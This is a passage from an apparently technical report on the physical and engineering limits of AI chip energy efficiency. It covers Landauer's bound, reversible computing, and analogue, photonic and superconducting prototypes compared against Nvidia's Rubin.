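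Later chips have passed that range. The H100 is rated at 2.8 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second per watt, the GB200 at 4.2 trillion and Rubin at 7.6 trillion. At 4 bits Rubin reaches 15 trillion, or 66 femtojoules per operation for the whole chip. If Katti and colleagues mean a single FLOP, Rubin, which is already on sale, is below their floor. If they mean a multiply-add, which counts as two operations, Rubin is just above it at 131 femtojoules. These are peak ratings, and real workloads use more energy per operation, but a physical floor would apply to the peak too.

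| Source | Energy (fJ) | What counts as one operation | What the energy covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.21 | A 4-bit FLOP, modelled on a multiplication | Gates and short wires of an ideal chip |
| Katti and colleagues | 100 | Not defined | Not defined |
| Sandia National Laboratories | 500–1,000 | An 8-bit operation | AI accelerators of 2019 |
| Mamaluy and colleagues | 0.03–0.05 | One transistor switch | One gate |
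| Mamaluy and colleagues | 100–5,000 | A digital multiply-add | Logic only |
| Mamaluy and colleagues | 10,000–100,000 | An operation of a GPU or TPU | Whole system |
| Rubin's rating | 66 | A 4-bit FLOP, half of a multiply-add | Whole chip at peak speed |

Mamaluy and colleagues' lowest figure for a multiply-add is also 100 femtojoules, but it is for 8-bit arithmetic on chips already built. It comes from a 2014 paper by Mark Horowitz, so it reflects much older transistors. At 30 to 50 attojoules per switching event, 100 femtojoules is enough for 2,000 to 3,300 events, which is consistent with Mamaluy and colleagues' statement that a digital multiply-add involves thousands of them.

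Their own limit for reliable switching is far lower, at 0.4 attojoules per switch. At that limit, the 3,000 switches in a multiply-add take 1.2 femtojoules, or 0.6 femtojoules per FLOP. Leaving out wires, that is 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, about a third of Ho and colleagues' mean and well within its uncertainty. The two analyses therefore largely agree on the physics but differ on how close conventional transistors can come to the limit.

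Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) also describes conventional logic as "fast approaching practical limits". Like the other pessimistic sources, it argues for a different kind of hardware, which is a reason to emphasise those limits. The concern is still reasonable on engineering grounds. With today's gate capacitance, a switch would have to run at about 0.08 V to use 0.4 attojoules, and at that voltage leakage would take more energy than switching. Reaching 0.4 attojoules at a workable voltage would require much smaller gates, but the IEEE and imec forecasts both show the spacing between gates levelling off at around 40 nanometres.

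## Landauer's bound applied to a floating-point operation

Landauer's bound is the least heat a computer must release to erase one bit. At room temperature, a computer can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used this figure to estimate a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ eight-bit FLOP per joule, about four million times Rubin's 8-bit rating. Conventional circuits that switch reliably could reach only about 220 times Rubin's rating, because they lose far more energy per operation than the erasures require. In principle, a computer could avoid most of the erasures and exceed Forethought's estimate.

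### The heat from erasing one bit

The derivation rests on the second law of thermodynamics. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k_B ln W, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, apply this to a memory that holds one bit:

1. Before the erasure, the memory holds 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its entropy is k_B ln 2.
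2. The erasure puts the memory into state 0, whatever it held before. Only one state is left, so the entropy is k_B ln 1 = 0.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k_B ln 2. At temperature T, they gain that much by absorbing heat of k_B T ln 2.

At 300 K:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 300 K × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule

Ho and colleagues give k_B T ln 2 as 4 × 10⁻²¹ J, which is the value of k_B T alone. The error hardly affects their efficiency ceiling for conventional chips, because they then raise the energy by one to two orders of magnitude for reliability.

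The bound is proportional to temperature, so a chip at 100 °C must release at least 3.6 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit erased. Cooling a chip from 300 K to 4 K would cut the minimum heat released in the chip 75-fold, but it would not reduce the minimum total energy, because even an ideal refrigerator needs work to move that heat to surroundings at 300 K. The heat and the work together equal the bound at 300 K.

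The same reasoning applies to logic gates. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 does not determine the inputs. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that computers inevitably use such functions and that each use releases heat of the order of k_B T.

### Tests with a single particle

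For about fifty years nobody tested the bound, partly because the heat is too small to measure directly. Physicists can now infer the heat from the motion of one microscopic particle and the forces they apply to it.

In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues used a laser to hold a glass bead, two micrometres wide, in water. The laser switched rapidly between two points, creating two wells where the bead could rest, the left representing 0 and the right 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells from over 8 k_B T to 2.2 k_B T, moved the water to push the bead towards one chosen well, and raised the barrier again.

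The experimenters typically averaged the heat over more than 600 cycles. Slower erasure brought this average closer to the bound. The bound applies only to the average, and some cycles released less heat than the bound or even absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules happened to push the bead in the right direction.

In this experiment, at most about 95 per cent of the cycles ended in the chosen well. This matters because imperfect erasure has a lower bound. If a fraction p of the attempts succeeds, the minimum heat is

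k_B T × [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

An erasure that succeeds 95 per cent of the time must release at least 0.49 k_B T of heat on average, compared with 0.69 k_B T for a perfect erasure. Bérut and colleagues estimated the heat of a perfect erasure by averaging only the successful runs, which is an approximation.

In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer avoided this problem by using a higher barrier. A camera tracked a fluorescent particle, and a computer adjusted an electric force on it every 10 milliseconds to imitate two wells. As a control, they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side. The particle could then end up in either well, so the cycle erased nothing.

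| | Bérut and colleagues | Jun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Particle width (micrometres) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Highest barrier (k_B T) | over 8 | 13 |
| Successful erasures | up to about 95% | all |
| Average energy for very slow erasure (k_B T) | 0.72 | 0.71 ± 0.03 |
| The same without erasure (k_B T) | – | 0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Landauer's bound (k_B T) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The control is the strongest part of the evidence because both procedures moved the barrier in the same way, but only the one that reduced two possible states to one needed close to k_B T ln 2. Some physicists and philosophers still dispute the principle's foundations. Both experiments also calculated the energy from the particle's path instead of measuring heat with a thermometer, and they left out the far larger amounts that the laser, camera and computer used.

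### The extra cost of erasing quickly

The bound is reachable only if the erasure takes unlimited time. For their bead, Bérut and colleagues found that the average heat followed

heat = k_B T × (0.69 + 8.15 ÷ τ)

where τ is the time in seconds during which they pushed the bead. A push of 40 seconds adds 0.2 k_B T, while one of 8 seconds adds about 1 k_B T and more than doubles the heat.

Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated how small this extra cost can be if the experimenter has full control over the forces. For a particle with diffusion constant D and a variance in position of V, the minimum work lies between two limits:

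k_B T × (ln 2 + V ÷ 2Dτ) and k_B T × (ln 2 + 2V ÷ Dτ)

The extra term comes from friction. Moving a particle twice as fast doubles the drag, and the energy lost is drag times distance. The lower limit applies to very fast erasure, where the best method pushes the particle just past the midpoint and then lets it settle. Compared with moving the particle all the way to the other well in the same time, this halves both the distance and the speed, which cuts the loss to a quarter. Proesmans and colleagues found that the extra energy loss in earlier experiments was about three to six times the optimum.

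Electronics need not be as slow as the bead, because the extra energy grows with the square of the distance, and a transistor moves electrons over tens of nanometres instead of about a micrometre. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, modelled a bit stored as the presence or absence of one electron-like particle. Their results suggest that the shortest time in which information can be erased is ħ ÷ k_B T, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, or about 25 femtoseconds at room temperature. One clock tick of Rubin lasts about 16,000 times as long. Faster erasure still takes more energy, and *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) reports that for very fast erasure the energy rises much more steeply than 1 ÷ τ.

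Erasing data more slowly does not always save energy in real memory. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) reports measurements on RAM cells in which heat increased in proportion to the duration of the erasure. A likely reason is that the cells draw current for as long as they are on, like the leaking transistors described earlier.

### Forethought's ten erasures per operation

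A limit in bits per joule says nothing about FLOP per joule until someone estimates how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) does this for 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two of them and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate results and rounds the total to 10. It rounds Landauer's bound down to 3 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, which gives:

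3 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

Forethought estimates that current chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude of possible improvement before Landauer's bound. It calls the work a rough research note and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods. The 10¹³ figure is reasonable, since it lies between Rubin's 8-bit and 4-bit ratings.

The allowance for intermediate results is too small for an ordinary circuit. The simple 8-bit multiplier described earlier has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. An AND gate turns two bits into one and a full adder turns three into two, so each loses roughly one bit. A half adder loses about half a bit, because 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 give the same output. The multiplier therefore loses about 116 bits, and adding the product to a 32-bit running total loses about 32 more, for a total of about 148 bits per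 multiply-add, or 74 per FLOP. This count is for whole numbers. An 8-bit floating-point multiplier is smaller, because it multiplies only four significant bits, but floating-point addition needs extra circuits to line up the numbers.

Each transistor that switches in a conventional chip loses its full switching energy, whether or not it erases a bit, so the energy lost depends on how many transistors switch. The earlier figure of 3,000 switches per multiply-add gives 1,500 per FLOP. The table adds these corrections one at a time, using Mamaluy and colleagues' values of 0.4 attojoules (about 100 k_B T) for the minimum energy for reliable switching and 31 attojoules for a current transistor.

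| What an 8-bit FLOP uses | Energy (J) | FLOP per joule | Relative to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One erasure at Landauer's bound | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | × 46 million |
| 10 erasures (Forethought) | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | × 4.6 million |
| 74 erasures, counting every gate | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ | × 620,000 |
| 1,500 switches at Landauer's bound | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | × 31,000 |
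| 1,500 switches at 0.4 aJ | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | × 220 |
| 1,500 switches at 31 aJ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹³ | × 2.8 |
| Rubin's rating at full power | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.6 × 10¹² | 1 |

The last step, a factor of 2.8, covers wires, leakage, memory and control circuits. It depends on the assumed number of switches, which could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

The requirement that switching be reliable lowers the limit the most, by a factor of about 140. With this requirement, the limit is the 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule calculated earlier for conventional switching without wires, about 220 times Rubin's rating. Forethought also estimates that the current type of chip can improve by only about two orders of magnitude. The other four or more orders in its estimate would have to come from machines that lose much less energy per switch than is possible with reliable conventional logic.

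### Reliability and error-tolerant workloads

In a chip, an energy barrier keeps a stored 0 from turning into a 1, but thermal noise occasionally carries the state over it. For a barrier of height E, the probability per attempt is roughly e^(−E ÷ k_B T). A barrier of only k_B T ln 2 gives a probability of one half, which is too high to store a bit reliably.

Rubin's 336 billion transistors and 2.38 GHz clock give 8 × 10²⁰ chances of an error every second, or 2.5 × 10²⁸ a year. Limiting errors to one a year requires an energy barrier of about 65 k_B T for a single chip, or about 77 k_B T across a cluster of 100,000 chips. Because noise can disturb a transistor more than once per clock cycle, and transistors vary, 100 k_B T is a sensible design value.

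The next table gives estimates of how far below this level energy use could fall for error-tolerant work, such as running a neural network. The estimates assume that each of an operation's 1,500 switches has one chance to fail.

| Energy per switch (k_B T) | Chance of error per switch | Operations with an error | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | practically none | – |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁸ | × 2 |
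| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 320,000 | × 5 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 15 | × 10 |

Errors increase exponentially as the energy falls, so tolerating them can reduce the energy by only perhaps a factor of five to ten. A network might well cope with one faulty operation in 320,000 if the fault is in a low-order digit, but not with one in 15 if faults also affect signs and exponents. The control circuits need the full energy barrier in any case. Allowing one erasure in a hundred to fail lowers Landauer's bound itself only from 0.69 k_B T to 0.64 k_B T.

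Today's transistors are far from the point where this choice arises, since switching one takes 31 attojoules, or about 7,500 k_B T. In 2012, Bérut and colleagues wrote that silicon circuits used about 1,000 times Landauer's bound per logic operation, and cited predictions that they would reach it within a couple of decades. Fourteen years later, switching a single transistor still takes more than 10,000 times the bound.

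The energy used to raise a barrier can be mostly recovered if the barrier moves gradually. Jun and colleagues raised and lowered a barrier of 13 k_B T in every cycle, yet the average work for slow erasure approached 0.71 k_B T. They recovered nearly all the energy they put into the barrier. Conventional circuits lose this energy as heat because they charge and drain each gate abruptly. A circuit that moved its barriers gradually could be reliable and still use less than 100 k_B T per switch.

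### Bennett's argument that computing need not erase

Landauer thought that irreversible steps were inevitable in a computer. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed that they are not. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, described a machine that works in three stages:

1. It runs the program and records every intermediate result, so that each step has a unique predecessor.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory.
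3. It runs the program backwards, using the record to undo each step, until the record is blank again.

Erasing the record would bring all the heat back, but the machine can instead remove the record by reversing the steps that produced it. As Bennett points out, this is possible because the program and its input fully determine the record. At the end, only the input and the answer remain. The machine has to take each step twice and needs enough memory for the record.

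Applied to AI arithmetic, the argument makes Forethought's ten erasures look high instead of low. A multiply-add takes numbers a and b and a running total s, and replaces s with s + ab. If the chip keeps a and b, it can recover the old total by subtracting ab, so the step loses no information. Multiplying two matrices of n by n numbers takes 2n³ FLOP. If the chip then clears both 8-bit input matrices and keeps the product, it erases 16n² bits:

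16n² ÷ 2n³ = 8 ÷ n bits per FLOP

For n = 4,096, that is about 0.002 bits per FLOP, or 1/5,000 of what Forethought assumes. The result holds for exact arithmetic with reversible gates. But floating-point addition normally rounds the sum, and a reversible chip would have to store or erase the lost digits.

Forethought acknowledges that reversible computing could exceed its limit. Experiments also support the physical side of Bennett's argument. A control experiment by Jun and colleagues needed almost no work, and *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes another in which moving charge through a resistor without erasing information dissipated much less energy than k_B T ln 2. Neither experiment performed a calculation or tested whether reversible circuits save energy at useful speeds.

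### What the bound rules out

Under Landauer's bound, a machine at 300 K that repeatedly erases random bits must release an average of at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit. At that minimum, one megawatt could erase 3.5 × 10²⁶ bits a second. A megawatt can supply 178 Rubins, which together perform 3.1 × 10¹⁸ eight-bit FLOP/s. The bound would therefore allow them about 110 million erasures per operation, so it places no practical limit on today's chips.

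The bound applies only to machines that reuse their memory. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that a machine with a supply of blank memory could copy any amount of data into it with arbitrarily little heat. They stress that blank memory is a resource, because someone has to prepare it. A data centre constantly overwrites the same memory, so it cannot escape the bound this way.

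Landauer's bound alone does not set a minimum energy for a useful result. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) derives such a minimum by assuming that a system's intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations it performs. Perrier argues that planning merges possible histories and overwrites memory. However, Bennett's construction can do the same calculation while keeping a record of what it merges, so the assumption may hold for present machines without being a law of physics. Perrier says it is unclear how far the approach generalises.

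Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on 20 trillion tokens. At 17 bits each, enough for a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, they amount to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ bits. Erasing all these bits at Landauer's bound would release only about a millionth of a joule. By contrast, the training run's 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 4.4 × 10¹¹ joules, or about 120 megawatt-hours, even at Rubin's peak 4-bit rating.

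## Prototypes that depart from conventional digital chips

A conventional circuit loses the full C × V² whenever it charges and drains a gate or wire, and the ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated depends on that loss. Engineers have built prototypes of four kinds of hardware that avoid part of this loss. Reversible logic recovers the charge, analogue memory and photonic processors multiply with far fewer switching events, and superconducting circuits need very little energy per switch. So far none has matched Rubin's four-bit rating for matrix arithmetic per joule. The closest, an analogue chip from IBM, reaches about two thirds of that rating.

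### Reversible logic

A conventional gate connects an empty capacitance directly to the full supply voltage. The current then flows across a large voltage difference, which wastes energy however well the transistor conducts. Adiabatic circuits raise the supply voltage gradually, which keeps the voltage across the conducting path small throughout, as *RENESIS* (2026) explains. If a steady current charges a capacitance C to voltage V through a resistance R in time T:

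current = C × V ÷ T

heat = current² × R × T = (RC ÷ T) × C × V²

Doubling the ramp time therefore halves the heat. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back to the supply, which can reuse its energy. For the 64-attofarad gate described earlier, with an assumed resistance of 10,000 ohms, RC is 0.64 picoseconds. Ramping the voltage up over 500 picoseconds and down over another 500 would lose 0.26 per cent of C × V², about 1/390 of the loss from abrupt switching.

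The logic also has to avoid erasing information. An adiabatic gate that erases a bit usually drains a charged node abruptly, and *RENESIS* notes that the energy lost is closer to C × V² than to k_B T ln 2, which is thousands of times smaller. Reversible circuits therefore follow Bennett's method of keeping intermediate results and undoing them later, which adds signal lines, unused outputs and steps. *RENESIS* is a design tool that converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible one and compares this overhead with the energy recovered.

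The speed penalty matters less for AI than for most computing. AI work divides well among many processors, so an owner can run more chips more slowly (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Halving the clock rate cuts a chip's power by a factor of four, though Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, described this to FirstPrinciples as a cut in energy. Each operation uses half the energy, and the chip does half as many operations per second. Two chips at half speed therefore do the same work as one at full speed for half the power. By this rule, a tenfold saving takes ten times as many chips, and leakage eventually ends the gain.

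Simulated circuits save much less energy than the ideal formula suggests. Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial simulated a library of adiabatic gates in TSMC's 16-nanometre process in *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (2026). Single gates used up to 3.83 times less energy than conventional ones, and an adder up to 5.3 times less. The best supply waveform was nearly triangular. A companion study, *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16 nm FinFET* (2026), attributes the remaining losses to the transistors' threshold voltage, redundant charging of the output and the complexity of the logic. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) reports a circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, but this also appears to be a simulation.

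Vaire's Ice River chip, made in a 22-nanometre process, contains adders, shift registers and a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth to supply the gradual voltage ramps. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation in an August 2025 test. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip resonator, and that neither alone can reuse a meaningful amount of energy.

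Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which relays a report by EE Times, gives more detail:

| Load on the resonator | Energy, conventional ÷ resonant | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitor array, measured | 1.77 | 44% |
| Adder, measured | 1.41 | 29% |
| Simulation before the test | 2 | 50% |

At a data rate of 500 megahertz, Vaire compared the resonator with a standard driver that switches the voltage abruptly. If both drove the same reversible adder, the saving over a normal adder would be smaller than the reported one, because reversible gates are more complex. The results are also ratios within a 22-nanometre process, so they can't be compared with Rubin's energy per FLOP.

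In Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, Earley says the logic on this chip was "intentionally kept relatively simple and unoptimized" and that the second chip will aim for competitive power, performance and area. Vaire has also claimed that its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, including AI, but nobody had independently verified this when Kahn (2025) reported it. According to FirstPrinciples, the company projects savings of up to 4,000 times and a competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Vaire's list of news articles runs to September 2026 and includes no newer chip result.

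Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) wrote that engineers had known the general method behind adiabatic circuits for over 20 years, but that its slowness and considerable circuit overhead had prevented wide use. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, though it still has to recover more energy and scale up.

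### Analogue computing in memory

Analogue memory stores each weight as the conductance of a small device and applies each input as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through the device is voltage times conductance, which does the multiplication. Devices in the same column share an output wire, where their currents add up. Three inputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 volts and conductances of 10, 5 and 20 microsiemens give:

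0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 microamperes

A column with hundreds of devices does hundreds of multiply-adds at once in this way. The main attraction, according to *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022), is that the weights never move. A conductance cannot be negative, so a weight that can take either sign needs at least two devices, and the chip subtracts one current from the other.

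The rest of the model is digital, so a converter must turn each column's current into a number. An exact sum of 256 products of 4-bit whole numbers takes 16 bits, and one of 8-bit numbers takes 24. Converters in such chips typically keep about eight bits. If thermal noise sets the limit, each additional bit roughly quadruples the energy of a conversion, because halving the noise requires four times the signal energy. Longer columns spread each conversion over more multiplications, but they increase the range of sums the converter has to distinguish.

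HERMES, a research chip that IBM reported in 2023, has 64 cores and stores weights in phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it has crystallized. Katti and colleagues list these measurements:

| HERMES, 14 nanometres | High precision | Low precision |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (10¹² operations per second) | 16.1 | 63.1 |
| Power (W) | 6.49 | 6.49 |
| Operations per joule (10¹²) | 2.48 | 9.76 |
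| Energy per operation (fJ) | 403 | 102 |

In its high-precision mode, HERMES is slightly less efficient than the H100 at dense 8-bit arithmetic. Its low-precision mode falls between Rubin's 8-bit rating of 7.6 × 10¹² and its 4-bit rating of 15 × 10¹². The 4-bit rating is the fairer comparison for language models. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) report in *Analog Foundation Models* that off-the-shelf language models do not reach even 4-bit-level performance on analogue hardware, because of its noise and the limited precision of its inputs and outputs. IBM made HERMES in a much older process than Rubin's, so a newer version could be more efficient, although analogue converters usually gain less from smaller transistors than digital logic does.

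The advantage could be much larger in text generation for very few users. At the 5.5 picojoules per bit given earlier for HBM2, a GPU needs about 25 picojoules to load a 4.5-bit weight from memory. If it uses the weight for only one multiply-add, which is two FLOPs, the loading alone takes about 12 picojoules per FLOP, or 30 to 120 times HERMES's energy per FLOP. With about 120 users in a batch, the GPU loads each weight once for all of them, and the loading energy per FLOP falls to HERMES's low-precision figure.

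Larger networks have run on related IBM chips. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights, stored in more than 140 million devices across five chips. The chips have converters but lack the digital cores and ordinary on-chip memory that a marketable product would need for the remaining steps, so their efficiency figures don't cover a complete system.

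In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, Mackin and Rasch ran a small language model of the same general type as today's large ones. The model's 12 layers share one set of 7.1 million weights, so a single chip could hold all the weights, using four devices for each. Its average accuracy over seven language tasks was 1.8 per cent below that of the floating-point version.

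In simulations and tests across several language tasks, Rahman and Qian found in *Attention Under Attack* that the parts of such a model most sensitive to noise are the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values for attention. A designer could keep those matrices digital, much as Nvidia leaves some layers in 16 bits during four-bit training. Multiplying queries by keys is also a poor fit for analogue memory, because both change with every input and the chip would have to keep rewriting its devices.

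Katti and colleagues consider the converters in HERMES a smaller problem than variation between devices, the low density of weights and the need to design algorithms and hardware together. Density is a severe limit for large models. *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* reports that HERMES has about 16 million devices, enough for 4 million weights at four devices each. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 700,000 such chips with a total area of about 100 square metres. Six Rubin GPUs can hold the same model in MXFP4.

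### Photonic processors

A photonic processor can represent an input as the brightness of a light beam. Sending the beam through a component that transmits 60 per cent of the light multiplies the input by 0.6. A detector then turns the light into an electric current, and combining beams or currents adds the products. Unlike a wire, a waveguide has no capacitance to charge, so the energy needed to send a signal hardly depends on distance. Many wavelengths can also share one waveguide.

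The light itself needs very little energy. A photon at 1,550 nanometres, a wavelength common in telecommunications, carries 0.128 attojoules. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N photons varies by about √N. To distinguish 256 levels, a detector needs about 256² = 65,536 photons, or 8.4 femtojoules. If that light carries the sum of 128 multiply-adds, or 256 operations, each operation uses 0.03 femtojoules. That is less than a conventional four-bit chip would use even at its efficiency ceiling.

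The electronics around the light use far more energy. Each input needs a digital-to-analogue converter and a driver for its modulator, the component that sets the beam's brightness. Each output needs a detector, an amplifier and an analogue-to-digital converter. The processors from two companies, Lightmatter and Lightelligence, use light for the inputs but add up the results electronically, according to *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*.

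Lightmatter's processor, which Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues (2025), in *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, presented in the journal Nature, puts numbers on this. It has six chips in one package, including four photonic cores with 128 by 128 multipliers each. Physics World reports a speed of 65.5 × 10¹² operations per second at 78 W of electrical and 1.6 W of optical power:

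65.5 × 10¹² ÷ 79.6 W = 0.82 × 10¹² operations per joule, or 1.2 picojoules each

That is about 60 per cent of the H100's 16-bit efficiency. The processor's number format is also less precise than 16-bit floating point. According to TechPowerUp's *Lightmatter Unveils Six-Chip Photonic AI Processor*, each block of numbers shares one exponent, much like the scale in MXFP4. The power figure covers the analogue circuits on the photonic cores, but it is unclear whether it includes external memory and cooling. If the 78 W excludes the electricity the lasers use to produce 1.6 W of light, the total is somewhat higher.

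Four cores, each with 128 by 128 multipliers, do 131,072 operations per step, counting each multiply-add as two. Reaching 65.5 × 10¹² operations a second takes 500 million steps a second, about a fifth of Rubin's clock rate. Light crosses a core in much less time than one step takes, so the electronics probably limit the speed.

Larger cores would need fewer conversions per operation. A grid of n by n multipliers has n inputs and n outputs but does n² multiply-adds, and Lightmatter's team says the design could grow to 512 by 512. If conversion used all the energy, a core that size would use a quarter as much energy per operation, or 0.3 picojoules, compared with about 0.45 to 0.6 for Rubin at 16 bits. The real gain would be smaller, because the number of weights to set grows with n² and light fades as it passes through more components.

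Earlier photonic processors could manage only simple demonstrations, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. Lightmatter's processor ran the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and programs that play Atari games, all without retraining. TechPowerUp calls the processor commercially available, but Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* presents the work as research for the future and says the company is now fully committed to connecting chips.

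Lower energy figures for photonic computing usually leave out more of the system. A table in the 2022 review *Photonic matrix multiplication lights up photonic accelerator and beyond* includes values from 31 attojoules to 270 femtojoules per multiply-add. Lightmatter's complete processor uses about 2,400 femtojoules per multiply-add, 9 to 80,000 times as much.

Keeping more of the calculation in light would avoid some conversions. *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence* (Zhou and Dong, 2026) describes the field as choosing between larger optical multipliers and networks that are optical from end to end. Fully optical networks need optical components for the nonlinear steps between multiplications. Williams, Jin and Papp used light in a resonator to perform the attention operation of a trained language model. Their result shows that such a step is physically possible,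 but not that it saves energy.

### Superconducting circuits and refrigeration

Some metals lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. Superconducting logic uses this in Josephson junctions, which are two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. When the current through a junction exceeds a threshold, it lets one quantum of magnetic flux pass, a fixed amount of 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds. With a typical threshold of 0.1 milliamperes, a switch takes about:

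10⁻⁴ A × 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ V·s = 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, or 0.2 attojoules

A basic superconducting junction uses about 0.2 attojoules per switching event, roughly 150 times less than the 31 attojoules of a current transistor. But it releases that heat at around 4 kelvin, and a refrigerator has to move the heat to room temperature. Large helium plants need roughly 400 W of electricity for each watt of heat they remove, which raises the total to about 80 attojoules per switching event, more than a transistor uses. Superconducting wires would still save energy because they carry signals almost without loss, but superconducting computers also need switches that use much less energy than the basic junction.

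*'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on one such device, which stores a bit in a single vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor, at −269 °C. Flipping the bit takes an estimated five times the minimum energy physics allows. That minimum, Landauer's bound, is 4 × 10⁻²³ J at this temperature, so a flip takes about 2 × 10⁻²² J. The next table adds the energy for refrigeration, using round figures for real machines, and compares the total with the transistor's.

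| Refrigerator | Electricity per unit of heat removed | Energy per flip (aJ) | Advantage over a 31 aJ switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | – | 0.0002 | × 155,000 |
| Thermodynamic ideal | 71 | 0.014 | × 2,200 |
| Large helium plant | about 400 | 0.08 | × 390 |
| Small laboratory cooler | about 7,000 | 1.4 | × 22 |

Amir puts the claimed advantage over today's chips at a millionfold before accounting for refrigeration. With a large helium plant, it would fall to about 2,500-fold. That would still be a large gain, but the device is a single memory bit and its energy use is an estimate. An arithmetic circuit would need thousands of these elements, a clock to drive them and connections to warmer memory, all of which would add heat to the refrigerator.

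### How the four compare

The table uses the devices above, with Rubin for scale.

| Hardware | Energy per operation | What the figure covers | Largest workload run | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible: Ice River | About 30% less than conventional; no figure per FLOP | Logic and on-chip power supply | Adder | Slow operation, low energy recovery |
| Analogue: HERMES | 100–400 fJ | Chip with weights and converters, no cooling | Image captions; 45-million-weight speech network on related chips | Device variation, few weights per chip |
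| Photonic: Lightmatter | 1,200 fJ | Processor and light; memory and cooling unclear | BERT and ResNet | Energy used by the electronics |
| Superconducting: vortex bit | 0.0000002 fJ per bit flip, estimated | One memory bit, no refrigeration | None | Refrigeration, no large circuits |
| Rubin at four bits | 66 fJ | Whole chip at peak speed | Language models with trillions of parameters | – |

Probabilistic hardware, such as that of the start-up Extropic, does not fit this table. Its circuits use thermal noise to produce random bits with adjustable probabilities, and many connected circuits together draw samples from a distribution. Samples cannot be converted to FLOPs at a fixed rate, so a fair comparison would measure the energy each kind of machine needs to produce a result of equal quality, such as an image. Existing large language models consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so they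 would need a different design to benefit from this hardware.

### What a large model's arithmetic would require

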